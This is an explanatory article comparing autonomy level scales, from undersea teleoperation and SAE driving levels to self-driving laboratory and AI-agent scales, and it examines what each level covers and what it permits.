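# Autonomy level scales for AI-driven scientific research

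## What an autonomy level scale is and where the idea comes from

An autonomy level scale is an ordered list of grades, usually numbered from 0 to 4 or 5. A system receives one grade, based on how much of a piece of work it carries out and decides without a person. Engineers wrote early scales of this kind for remotely controlled undersea machines and later ones for cars. Researchers have since written them for automated laboratories, AI agents and "AI scientists". AI scientists are systems, usually built on language models, designed to take a study through several stages, from idea to report.

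Suppose a chemist loads a machine with reagents one evening, sets the permitted range of temperatures and concentrations, instructs the software to look for the mixture that glows most brightly, and goes home. All night, pumps combine the liquids and a detector measures the glow. After each measurement, the software updates a statistical model of how brightness depends on the recipe and uses it to pick the next mixture. Nobody touches the machine until morning. Chemists call such a set-up a self-driving laboratory and its cycle a closed loop, because the result of one experiment determines the next without a person deciding. Before leaving, the chemist set both the goal and the search space, which is the set of mixtures the software may choose from.

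How autonomous is the machine? That depends on how much of the work the rater counts.

### The research loop

Research runs in a cycle, and the overnight machine has a different share in each step of it.

1. Choosing a question. The chemist decided that a brighter mixture was worth having. The machine had no part in this.
2. Forming a hypothesis, a claim that an experiment could support or undermine. The chemist suspected that these reagents could produce a strong glow. The software's model predicts a brightness for every mixture it has not tried, and people disagree about whether such a prediction deserves the name of hypothesis.
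3. Designing an experiment. The software picks the recipe, within the search space.
4. Running it. Pumps, heaters and the detector do this.
5. Analysing the result. The software converts the detector's signal into a brightness and updates the model.
6. Deciding what to do next. The software picks the next mixture. Whether to give up on these reagents, or to publish, remains the chemist's decision.

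A rater who counts only steps 3 to 5 will put the machine at the top of almost any scale. One who counts all six steps will put it somewhere in the middle, because it is in charge of three, has a partial role in two, and has no role in choosing the question. Both raters have described the same night correctly, so a level means little until its author says what work it covers.

### Automation, autonomy, capability and agency

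Automation means that a machine carries out steps, whether or not it chooses them. A pipetting robot that fills 96 wells from the same script every morning is automated, even though it chooses none of its steps.

Autonomy is how much of a stated task a system carries out and decides without a person's intervention. A system's autonomy therefore depends on the task. The overnight machine has high autonomy for finding the brightest mixture of these reagents, but low autonomy for learning something new about why mixtures glow.

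Capability is how well a system performs a task, regardless of how much supervision it gets. A language model is quite capable but has very little autonomy if it correctly answers difficult chemistry questions one at a time for a person who checks each answer.

Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals by choosing actions over time and adapting them to its environment. Suppose a program is trying to find a cheaper catalyst and a reagent goes out of stock. If the program finds a substitute and reorders the remaining experiments around it, it shows more agency than the overnight machine, which has only recipes to choose from. Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have no standard definition of an "agent". They treat autonomy as only one of five dimensions of what they call agenticness.

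### Who decides and who is told: the scale of 1978

Most later scales copy one of two templates. The older comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people and computers might share the remote control of undersea vehicles, and especially of their mechanical arms and sensors. People at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not. Sheridan later explained, in his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter that idea. The original table ran to three pages, but most readers know a condensed version with one line per level, such as the one that speakers showed at GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft:

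1. The person does the whole task.
2. The computer offers options.
3. The computer offers options and recommends one.
4. The computer picks an action, and the person decides whether to carry it out.
5. The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer picks an action and carries it out unless the person stops it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then tells the person.
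8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer does the whole task and leaves the person out.

Up to level 6, the steps concern who decides. From level 7 to level 9, the computer's power to act stays the same, but the person knows less and less about what it did. The steps therefore differ in kind as well as in size, since a person loses the chance to stop an action in going from level 6 to 7, but in going from 7 to 8 is just no longer automatically told about it.

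If the overnight machine logs every mixture for the chemist to read in the morning, it is at about level 7 for choosing mixtures. The same pumps and model would be at level 5 if the software displayed each proposed recipe and waited for the chemist to approve it. In both cases, the machine is at level 1 for choosing what to look for. Critics complained that the scale offered designers no guidance on which level to build, but Sheridan says it was never meant to. Human-factors researchers have since raised other objections to the idea of levels itself.

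### Who drives, who takes over and where: the driving levels

The car industry's template covers what happens when the machine fails and under what conditions it works, both of which Sheridan and Verplank's list leaves out. The template is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021), an edition of standard J3016, which this association of engineers first issued in 2014. Its committee largely adopted levels that the German Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before, and added one for full automation.

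The levels divide up what the standard calls the dynamic driving task, which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task does not include deciding whether, when and where to travel.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over on failure | Operating domain |
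|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A user who stands ready and becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
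| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 1 of the SAE driving scale, the system handles steering or speed, but not both at once. This control must also be sustained, so a car whose only automation is emergency braking stays at Level 0. At Level 3, the user does not have to watch the road but must be able to take over when the system signals, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At Level 4, no one has to take over. If something breaks, the system brings the car to a stable stop by itself, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition. Level 5 extends this to every road and all conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. For a general audience, SAE International has restated the scheme as questions about the driver, such as whether they have to supervise the feature and whether they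 are the backup when something goes wrong.

The last column of the table shows the operating domain (in full, operational design domain), which is the most important idea for laboratories. It is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as types of road, weather, speeds and times of day. SAE International treats the domain as independent of how work is divided between person and system, but says it combined the two into one set of numbers for simplicity. An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 must therefore give both the level and the domain.

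A higher autonomy level does not always mean a more capable machine. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because nothing unexpected can get onto their enclosed tracks. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is more capable and much harder to build. The search space matters in a similar way in a laboratory. Software can work autonomously more easily when it chooses among only a few hundred reagent mixtures known to be safe.

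The overnight machine fits the driving levels fairly well. Suppose a needle clogs at three in the morning. If the machine pages the chemist and depends on an answer, it resembles Level 3. If it closes its valves, cools the vessel and waits for morning, it resembles Level 4. But the driving levels leave out the choice of destination, which somebody still makes for a Level 5 car. In research, the equivalent is choosing the question. Someone who borrows the word "full" from the driving levels to describe a research system may mean one that can reach any goal a person sets, or one that also sets the goals.

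Two further rules in the standard are easy to overlook when borrowing from it. First, the level applies to the feature in use, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 valet parking. Second, the manufacturer assigns the level according to what the design is intended to do, because SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish it conclusively. A Level 4 prototype with a safety driver on board is therefore still Level 4, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still formally the person expected to take over when needed. The level describes the intended division of roles between user and system and does not measure how well the system performs its role.

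The standard also avoids the word "autonomous". Robotics researchers used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but it later came to mean little more than "automated". SAE International adds that even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands and so do not govern themselves. Most scales for research systems still use the word.

### What a level number permits

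Autonomy levels form an ordinal scale, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distance between them. If the ratings are honest, a reader can rank systems by level and count how many have reached level 3. Subtracting or averaging levels, or calling one system twice as autonomous as another, requires the further assumption that all the steps are the same size.

When autonomy levels are ordinal, a comparison of their averages can depend on how the levels are numbered. For example, laboratory A might have one system at level 1 and one at level 4, while laboratory B has two at level 3. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so B seems ahead. Renaming level 4 as "level 10" keeps the levels in the same order and changes nothing in either laboratory, but it raises A's average to 5.5, so A now seems ahead. An ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one numbering to the other.

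SAE International describes its driving levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they are only names, and forbids fractions such as 2.5. This seems too strong, because each row of the table gives the system another function or removes a limit, so the levels are ordered by how much of the driving the system does. The committee's explanation suggests it meant that the numbers do not rank features by merit, technical sophistication or order of arrival on the market.

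Some people use autonomy levels to compare systems, which works only if independent raters would give the same system the same level. Others use them to track progress. An ordinal scale can show that systems have moved up but not how fast, since the step from 2 to 3 may be far larger than the step from 3 to 4.

The third purpose is to set oversight. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) trace their scheme back to Sheridan and Verplank through the driving levels. They sort AI agents into three risk tiers. The lowest calls for documentation and audit logs, and the highest calls for checks such as third-party validation. On a five-level autonomy scale, levels 1 and 2 indicate low risk, 3 and 4 medium, and 5 high. They also score each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions of risk and average the scores, which assumes that the steps between scores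 are equal. In practice the average hardly matters, because the highest score decides the tier. A single 3 puts an agent in the high tier. An agent enters the medium tier if its highest score is 2 or its average reaches 1.5, but the average can't reach 1.5 unless some score is at least 2. Taking the highest score is valid on an ordinal scale because it requires only that the scores be ordered.

### Five approaches and three inferences

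Researchers and developers have taken five approaches to grading the autonomy of research systems. Chemists and materials scientists grade how much of an experiment runs without a person. Scales for general AI measure the role the person keeps, from operator to onlooker. Scales for AI scientists measure how much of the research process the system takes over. AI developers have begun to rate research work task by task and report the share that AI leads. Some researchers would replace the single level with several measures reported side by side.

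Whichever approach produced a level, readers tend to infer three things from it: that other scales would rate the same system similarly, that a higher level means a more agentic system, and that a higher level means better research. The last inference doesn't hold for driving, where the airport shuttle has been at Level 4 for decades but still drives no better than the car at Level 3.

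## Laboratory scales: how much of the experiment runs without a person

People who build automated laboratories mostly want to save human time at the bench. In *What is an autonomous lab?*, Ginkgo Bioworks writes that researchers in 2025 still do the overwhelming majority of experiments by hand, and it attributes slow progress in materials and medicine to a shortage of good experimental data rather than of ideas. The company has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but academic builders make a similar case in more detail. In *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology*, Garcia Martin, Radivojevic and colleagues (2022) point out that a laboratory with no manual steps can run day and night all year and repeat an experiment more exactly than people can. Its owner can double its output by buying a second set of machines. It can also produce data in the quantities that neural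 networks need before they work well.

Much of this gain comes only when the last manual step is automated. Suppose each cycle of an experiment takes an hour, including two minutes for a technician to carry a tray from an oven to a microscope. If the technician works 40 hours a week, the laboratory completes about 40 cycles a week. With a robot carrying the tray, it could run around the clock and complete 168. The manual step takes a thirtieth of each cycle, but relying on a technician for it cuts the laboratory's possible output by about three-quarters. A builder with this problem wants an autonomy level to show which steps still need a person.

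### A scale for engineering organisms

*Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (Beal and Rogers, 2020) adapts the SAE driving levels to synthetic biology, in which researchers engineer organisms by changing their DNA. It compares the investigator to a driver and the laboratory's equipment to the car. The work repeats a cycle of designing a piece of DNA, building it, testing it in cells and learning from the result.

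- **Level 0, No Autonomy.** People do essentially all the work. Beal and Rogers placed most work in most laboratories here.
- **Level 1, Investigator Assistance.** A machine does a narrow, laborious task such as pipetting, and a person sets it up carefully each time.
- **Level 2, Partial Autonomy.** The system helps without waiting for instructions on every detail. It might check its own operation against a list of likely problems, or fill in the details of a plan that a person has sketched.
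- **Level 3, Conditional Autonomy.** The system runs several design-build-test cycles unattended and involves people only when something anomalous happens or a batch is finished.
- **Level 4, Highly Autonomous Investigation.** The system carries out all protocols and routine analysis, as a laboratory assistant would. A person interprets the data in light of the goals and adjusts the plan.
- **Level 5, Machine Investigator.** A person sets the goals and receives the results.

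The largest change comes at Level 3. Each part of the workflow must already be at Level 2, the parts must work together, and results from one cycle must affect the next. In a modest example from Beal and Rogers, if a piece of DNA fails at the building stage, the system should at least not propose it again.

Beal and Rogers found a wide gap between demonstrations and ordinary equipment. Two robots, Adam and Eve, had arguably reached Level 4. Adam tested hypotheses about what genes do in yeast, and Eve looked for compounds to treat malaria. The tools that other laboratories could obtain reached Level 2 at best, and only in isolated parts of the cycle. Beal and Rogers thought the main obstacles lay between the stages, where someone had to turn the output of one stage into input for the next and put protocols and inventories into machine-readable form.

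Beal and Rogers place Cello, a program that designs genetic circuits, at Level 2. But Cello succeeds largely because its creators assembled a library of carefully measured genetic parts, and Beal and Rogers put that largely manual work at Level 1 at best. A rating based only on the software would leave that work out.

### Where "self-driving" begins

Garcia Martin and colleagues adopted these levels and proposed that, strictly speaking, only systems at Level 3 or above count as self-driving laboratories, because these systems close the loop, meaning they complete the cycle without a person.

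Others have used the name "self-driving laboratory" more loosely. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, also treat Level 3 as the minimum, but their list of notable self-driving laboratories in chemistry includes a 2022 system for improving a widely used reaction. Its software modelled the yields, and the system found much better conditions than chemists had been using. However, people dispensed the liquids, loaded the vials and analysed the products, which is clearly more than dealing with anomalies. *Scalable Thermoset Informatics Integrated with Autonomous Experimentation for On-Demand Discovery* uses a more careful name, calling its system for testing resins a "partial" self-driving lab. The system's software recommends four new mixtures at a time.

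A system can reach Level 3 without modern AI if it only has to close a loop around a simple measurement. Tobias and Wahab think a chemistry robot from 1988 meets the criteria, as does a 1982 system that adjusted its own solvents to separate mixtures of organic compounds.

The meaning of Level 4 has shifted too. In Beal and Rogers' definition, a person adjusts the plan after seeing the data. Tobias and Wahab describe a system that revises its own hypotheses once a scientist has supplied the first ones. The change may come from Beal and Rogers' examples, since they placed Adam and Eve so high because the two systems could adjust hypotheses.

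### Grading a laboratory by its least automated part

Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, divide the work differently. Hung and three of the six other authors worked at Toyota Research Institute, which collaborates with university and national laboratories on materials. Their scale runs from L0 to L5, again after the driving levels, and has five categories of work:

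- process execution, the physical work of making, moving and measuring samples;
- data analysis, meaning calculations that need no knowledge of the particular experiment;
- data interpretation, which does need such knowledge;
- decision making about the next step;
- communication, which passes information from one step to the next.

Each level sets a minimum for every category, so the least automated category determines the level. Hung and colleagues illustrate this with a study to find better ways to charge batteries. Software analysed and interpreted the data and chose the next charging protocol, and machines did most of the physical work. All of that met the standard for L3, but people had to put the cells into the test equipment, start and stop the cycling, and decide when the experiment was complete. The links between steps therefore did not meet the L3 standard, and the study received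 L2.

They rate an automated test stand for battery electrolytes L3 because it runs a whole workflow by itself, even though people refill it. They give L1 to a study in which a computer predicted a new oxide and people then did nearly all the work of making and measuring it. In 2024, Hung and colleagues placed most laboratories focused on accelerating discovery between L0 and L2, with a few entering L3.

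Grading by the minimum suits a builder looking for the next bottleneck, but a brief manual step lowers the level as much as a long one. Repeatedly charging and discharging a battery takes far longer than putting it into a machine, so the people in the battery study may hardly have slowed it down. A reader who sees only "L2" also can't tell that four of the five categories had reached L3. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately put several aspects of hardware and software onto one axis.

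Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2024), in *Transforming science labs into automated factories of discovery*, proposed five levels, A1 to A5, that stay closer to the physical work. Their laboratory's page, UNC-Chapel Hill's *Laboratory Automation*, presents them as levels of automation rather than autonomy. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* applies levels with the same names to robots in chemistry. At A1, a machine does single tasks such as dispensing liquid, and people do most of the work. At A2, it does several steps in a row after people set it up, and they supervise. At A3, it carries out all of the synthesis and measurement, but a person deals with unexpected conditions. RoboChem, a University of Amsterdam platform that runs reactions and improves their conditions, is an example of A3. At A4, the system also sets up the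 experiment and adapts to unusual conditions, with minimal human input. A5 is full automation. The steps from A2 to A4 follow the pattern of the driving levels.

### A scale for shared facilities

*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes a scale called BASE for large shared X-ray and neutron sources. It argues that earlier scales assume a laboratory whose owner can spend weeks training software on one instrument, whereas a visitor to a shared facility may have the instrument for only 48 to 96 hours. Software there has to work on arrival, so in practice its developers train it beforehand in a simulation.

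BASE grades how much of the thinking has moved from person to machine. A robot that changes samples a hundred times a second has no autonomy on this scale if it follows a fixed script.

At Level 0, a person does everything. At Level 1, a script runs to the end even if the sample has fallen apart. At Level 2, the system adjusts the measurement using a simple reading, as autofocus does. At Level 3, it identifies what it is looking at and seeks out the features the user cares about, such as a notch where a battery particle is likely to crack. At Level 4, it plans a campaign across many samples, and a person can veto major changes. At Level 5, it forms hypotheses, tests them and updates its physical model by itself.

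The step to Level 3 is difficult because detectors at these facilities often record patterns that a computer must process before they reveal anything about the sample. Le Houx calls this the Inference Barrier. The system must read the detector, send the data, reconstruct the sample, decide what to do and move the instrument before the sample has changed too much. The total delay must not exceed *t*/κ, where *t* is the time the process takes to move by the smallest distance the user wants to resolve and κ is a safety factor of at least 10.

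Le Houx gives the example of a crack that grows by 1 micrometre a second and must be seen at a resolution of 100 nanometres. The crack covers that distance in 100 milliseconds, so the whole loop must take no more than 10 milliseconds. But sending one 100-megabyte image over a standard 10-gigabit connection takes about 80 milliseconds. Even if the crack grew eight times more slowly, the transfer alone would take up all the available time. When the loop is too slow, Le Houx says, the system falls back from Level 3 to Level 1 and only records. The same software on the same instrument can therefore be at Level 3 for a slow process and Level 1 for a fast one. One way round this is to base decisions on less data, such as a few flat projections of the sample instead of a full three-dimensional image.

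Le Houx rated five existing systems and placed two at Level 3. One of these, ANDiE, uses a physical model of magnetism to find the temperature at which a material's magnetic order changes. Two other systems received Level 2 because they improve how the instrument scans but don't predict what the sample will do. The fifth received "Level 2+". SAE International forbids in-between grades like this in its scale for cars.

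### Rating software and hardware separately

BASE mostly covers decisions, while the A1 to A5 levels mostly cover physical work. Tom, Schmid and colleagues (2024) rate decisions and physical work separately in their review, *Self-Driving Laboratories for Chemistry and Materials Science*. Tobias and Wahab present this scheme as a grid, with software and hardware each rated from 0 to 3.

The hardware rating depends on how much of the experiment is done by machines. At 0, people do the experiment by hand. At 1, a machine does a single task or experiment, and at 2 it does several in succession. At 3, people only restock, reset and maintain the laboratory.

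The software rating depends on who chooses experiments and who sets the search space. At 0, people do both. At 1, the computer chooses experiments for one cycle, and at 2 it does so over many cycles, each informed by the last. At 3, the computer also sets the search space. When both ratings are 2 or lower, they combine into an overall level as follows.

| | Hardware 0: manual | Hardware 1: one automated task | Hardware 2: automated workflow |
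|---|---|---|---|
| **Software 0: person chooses** | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| **Software 1: computer chooses for one cycle** | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| **Software 2: computer chooses over many cycles** | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

Level 5 requires a 3 for both software and hardware, and Tobias and Wahab say nobody has demonstrated it.

If the pumps on the overnight machine from the previous section break, its software still chooses every mixture and learns from each result, but a student has to mix the liquids, carry the vial to the detector and type in the brightness. This setup scores 2 for software and 0 for hardware, which makes it Level 2 overall. If the pumps work but the software is gone, the chemist writes out a hundred recipes, and the machine mixes and measures them all overnight. That setup scores 0 for software and 2 for hardware, so it is also Level 2. The two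 need completely different improvements, because the first lacks a robot to do the student's work and the second lacks software to do the chemist's planning.

*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* describes existing laboratories like the second one, called cloud laboratories. Users submit experiments as code over the internet and receive the data without visiting. The facility does the physical work, but the user chooses the experiments.

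In this part of the grid, the overall level is the sum of the two ratings. A step in software counts as much as a step in hardware, even though the ratings are ordinal and nothing shows that the steps are equal. Tobias and Wahab themselves think software matters more for scientific progress. They argue that laboratory robots may be faster and more consistent than people but almost never do anything a person could not.

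That argument underrates speed. One mobile robot in their review performed 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, a pace that would be hard to sustain for a person who could do any one of them. Still, fast hardware is of little use if the software chooses uninformative experiments, and good planning software achieves little if each result takes a month. Either one can hold a laboratory back, so the two separate ratings are more useful than their sum.

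### Why some researchers would stop below the top

Hung and colleagues wrote their levels after finding that many researchers did not want full autonomy. In spring 2023, they advertised a survey by email and social media and received 102 responses from people in different kinds of institutions and roles. Some worked mainly at the bench and others in computation or theory. Hung and colleagues warn that recruiting this way may have biased the results.

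The best evidence on how many people prefer partial automation comes from a question about which research tasks they would not want to automate. Only 54 experimentalists answered it. About 14 of them (26%) were comfortable with automating their whole workflow. The other 40 or so wanted people to keep doing some tasks, such as forming hypotheses, setting objectives, designing experiments, interpreting data, or stepping in during a complex experiment.

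Their reasons varied. One respondent said that working through data step by step can reveal irregularities that disappear from the fully processed version. Some doubted that a robot had enough knowledge of the field, and others enjoyed the work. People with little experience of automation wanted a manual way to check the results, whereas self-described experts had no concerns about trust.

Hung and colleagues were surprised that respondents preferred not to automate tasks they considered unsafe. People and robots usually share a room, and a robot that doesn't recognise a spill can endanger everyone nearby.

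The same survey also supports the builders. Among 65 experimentalists who ranked their reasons to automate, efficiency came first by a wide margin. Of the 55 who answered a question about the slowest step in their own work, 64% wanted to automate it. Many respondents apparently wanted machines to speed up their work while people kept control of the ideas. But the survey is small and took place within months of ChatGPT's release, so opinions on automating ideas may have changed since.

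Le Houx's reasons for stopping at Levels 3 and 4 have more to do with damage and blame. Le Houx accepts Level 5 as an aspiration for laboratories that own their equipment, and cites the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory at Berkeley, as an example. At a national facility, though, a mistake can be extremely expensive. Software that controls the hardware could drive parts into each other, destroy the equipment around a sample or cause a loss of the beam, and repairs would take time away from other users. Visitors also bring very different experiments, so software that chooses what to investigate would repeatedly encounter situations its developers had not prepared it for.

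Liability is also harder to settle at higher levels, because a Level 4 system acts on probabilities, whereas a Level 1 script does the same thing every time. Le Houx therefore keeps a person with a veto at Level 4 and requires developers to pass a test in a simulated facility before their software can control the real one. If an accident then happens, the facility is liable if the simulator had assigned it a very low probability, and the user is liable if that probability was reasonable. But elsewhere in the paper, Le Houx holds the facility responsible whenever its safety hardware fails to block an unsafe command, so different parties could be liable for the same accident under the two rules.

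Software that seeks out data it can't predict may also spend a visitor's beamtime studying a faulty detector, because a fault can produce very surprising data. Le Houx would therefore allow Level 4 first for routine mapping. Experiments that explore unknown ways for a material to fail would stay at Level 3, with a person checking the results. Le Houx calls the plan a theoretical blueprint, and no one has yet shown that it would prevent accidents.

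Some materials scientists have reached a similar view, though not out of concern about particle beams. *Data-Driven Materials Science for Energy-Sustainable Applications*, which uses Tom and colleagues' levels, reports that Level 4 systems with a person in the loop tend to be preferable in practice.

### What a level leaves out about performance

In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) wrote as chemical engineers trying to decide what to build. They found it hard to choose a design from published studies, because a laboratory that solves one problem quickly may be badly suited to another. An autonomy level alone would not be enough to choose a design, so they made autonomy one of seven things to report.

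Volk and Abolhasani describe four degrees of autonomy. In a "piecewise" system, a person carries data to the software and instructions back to the machines. In a "semi-closed-loop" system, the machines and software communicate directly, but a person still does some step, such as taking a measurement or resetting the equipment. A "closed-loop" system runs experiments without human intervention. A "self-motivated" system would also choose its own scientific objectives. Volk and Abolhasani knew of no such system.

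Lower degrees of autonomy are still useful. A piecewise system is the easiest to build and suits expensive experiments, because a person can reject a bad suggestion before anyone wastes material on it. It is a poor choice when the software needs thousands of results.

The next measure is operational lifetime, which is how long the system can keep working. They want researchers to report it with and without human help, and to separate what a system has done from what it could do in theory. For example, they class their own reactor, which builds up material in layers inside tiny droplets, as closed-loop, but one of its ingredients spoils within two days. The reactor can run for a month if someone prepares fresh supplies, and for two days if no one does. The term "closed-loop" covers both cases, so a laboratory planning its staffing also needs the lifetimes.

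Throughput is the number of experiments or measurements made in a given time. In theory, the same reactor could take 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed, but it took about 100 an hour in the slower reactions that Volk and Abolhasani studied.

Precision is how closely repeated runs of the same experiment agree. To measure it, they recommend running a different, randomly chosen experiment between repeats, because consecutive repeats can bias the result. They also simulated a search through six variables and added increasing random error to the measurements. As the error grew, the software's best result got worse. They conclude that high throughput often can't make up for imprecise experiments, which qualifies the builders' case for more data.

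Material use measures how much each experiment consumes, with separate figures for hazardous and valuable substances. The example systems used between 0.06 and 0.2 millilitres per sample. Small quantities save money and reduce waste. They also make accidents easier to contain, so a laboratory can risk trying reactions whose results it can't predict.

The other two measures are the range of experiments the system can run and how efficiently its software finds good ones. Volk and Abolhasani suggest testing that efficiency against random choice. Of 17 studies they examined, 11 did not compare their software with any alternative, and 12 gave no data on precision. Without a comparison, readers can't tell whether a closed loop that ran for days did any better than picking recipes at random.

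### Who chose the question and the search space

Volk and Abolhasani found no figures in those 17 studies for the range of experiments each system could reach. People usually choose the search space before a closed loop starts, and most of the level scales also give it little weight. The table gives the top level of each scale and how it treats the choice of goal or search space.

| Scale | Top level | What it requires | Goal or search space |
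|---|---|---|---|
| Beal and Rogers | 5, Machine Investigator | System runs the laboratory and interprets the results | Person sets the goals |
| Hung and colleagues | L5 | Full autonomy, with people stepping in only as necessary | Choice of goal is outside the five categories |
| Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz | A5 | Full automation, beyond the minimal human input of A4 | No mention in A1 to A4 |
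| Le Houx (BASE) | 5, Autonomous | System tests hypotheses and updates its physical model without people | System forms the hypotheses |
| Tom and colleagues | 5 | Fully automated laboratory and software rated 3 | Computer sets the search space |
| Volk and Abolhasani | Self-motivated | Closed loop with objectives of its own | System chooses the objectives |

The omission is odd for Hung and colleagues, because their respondents said hypotheses and objectives were among the things that should remain with people, yet none of the five categories covers them. A laboratory could therefore reach L5 whether a person or a machine chose the question. Beal and Rogers do consider how broad a system's abilities are, but they put this "scope" on a separate axis, so it does not affect the level.

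The scales that cover the choice of goal or search space mostly do so at their highest level. Below that, a system that picks from 50 recipes can receive the same level as one that picks from 50 billion, even if the people who drew up the list had already excluded the interesting options. The chemistry robot of 1988 could change the quantity of one acid and the reaction time. Tobias and Wahab place it at Level 3, alongside the mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found better catalysts for making hydrogen from water.

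## Scales for general AI: what role the person keeps

A laboratory's autonomy level usually changes only when someone buys a robot or rewrites the software. An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions such as searching the web or running code. Its level can change in seconds if the user ticks a box that lets it act without asking. The overnight machine likewise dropped two levels on Sheridan and Verplank's list once it had to wait for the chemist's approval.

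Some researchers conclude that autonomy is a relation between a system and a person, and that whoever deploys the system chooses its level of autonomy. On this view, a model by itself has no autonomy level. Lassiter and Bent sort scales for AI agents by whether they grade the agent's task performance, the agent's role, or the user's role. Scales that grade either role reflect the relational view.

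### Capability on one scale, autonomy on another

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sets out one scheme for capability and another for autonomy. They are meant to provide a common way to describe progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks.

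The capability scheme is a grid that rates systems by performance and classes them as narrow or general. Performance starts at Level 0, which means no AI. A Level 1 or "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of performance among adults with the relevant skill, and a Level 5 system outperforms everyone. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, received Level 5 as a narrow system. ChatGPT received Level 1 as a general system in September 2023 because it wrote short essays and simple code competently but did worse at most other tasks. These placements are approximate because Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count or propose a test.

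Their autonomy levels describe what the AI does for the person.

| Level | Role of the AI | Division of work | Example in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Person does everything | A historian reads letters in an archive and takes notes in pencil |
| 1 | Tool | Person controls the task and hands over routine parts | A search engine finds papers, and an app translates one of them |
| 2 | Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | A language model summarises a set of papers on request |
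| 3 | Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and settle goals together | A biologist and an AI system criticise and revise each other's hypotheses |
| 4 | Expert | AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does sub-tasks | An AI system plans a series of experiments and asks a technician to run them |
| 5 | Agent | AI is fully autonomous | An AI system studies a disease for a year and consults people when it needs to |

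Morris and colleagues' examples include search engines, translation apps and summaries. Their Level 4 example, the use of AI in discoveries such as protein folding, seems misplaced. AlphaFold returns a structure only when a scientist submits a sequence, so by their definition it is a consultant. It probably looked like an expert because it performs so well, but the other scheme measures performance.

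"Levels of AGI" connects the two schemes by saying that capability "unlocks" autonomy levels without determining them. For example, the consultant role is likely to work with a narrow system at the 90th percentile or with a general system that is only Emerging. The general system can have a lower grade because its abilities are uneven, so it may perform well above that grade on the task at hand. The paper predicts that the agent role will need a general system at the 99th percentile or above. These are predictions about when a role will work well, and a developer can still give an AI system a role it can't handle.

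People may prefer to give AI a less autonomous role even when a more autonomous one is available. Morris and colleagues note that people learning to drive may want a car with no automation even when Level 5 cars are common. Similarly, a professor might ask a new doctoral student to read 30 papers without AI so the student learns how to read them.

### What the user can still do

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) go further in separating autonomy from capability. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designs it to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the user's role.

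To show that this is a choice, they describe one imaginary agent at all five levels. The agent can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the model, tools and computer stay the same.

| Level | Role of the user | What the user can do | How the research proceeds |
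|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plan and direct everything, and call on the agent for help | User looks for reports, and agent suggests search terms and summarises on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan and the agent's work, share out tasks, take over at any time | Agent reads reports while user forms hypotheses and analyses data |
| L3 | Consultant | Comment, answer questions, pause the agent and request changes | Agent plans and carries out the review, and asks user which areas to explore |
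| L4 | Approver | Supply passwords, and approve or reject certain actions | Agent chooses sources and data, and asks user to confirm the report's format |
| L5 | Observer | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch | Agent turns the request into a finished report with code and figures |

The names are easy to confuse with those in the other scale. Morris and colleagues call the AI a "consultant" at Level 2, while Feng and colleagues use that name for the user at L3. Feng and colleagues also place OpenAI's former product Operator at L2, even though "operator" is their name for the user at L1.

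From L2 to L3, the user may lose the ability to take over the work or edit it directly. From L4 to L5, the user loses every way to change the agent's course except stopping it altogether.

Feng and colleagues see good uses for every level. L1 suits work where mistakes have serious consequences and someone must answer for them, or where the user wants to learn a skill. L4 suits a task with many small decisions, none of them very risky, although an agent that stores the user's passwords is a bigger security risk. They think the risks of L5 outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to correct them. They make exceptions for work so complex that the user's contributions would make it worse, and for closed environments where the agent can't affect anything outside.

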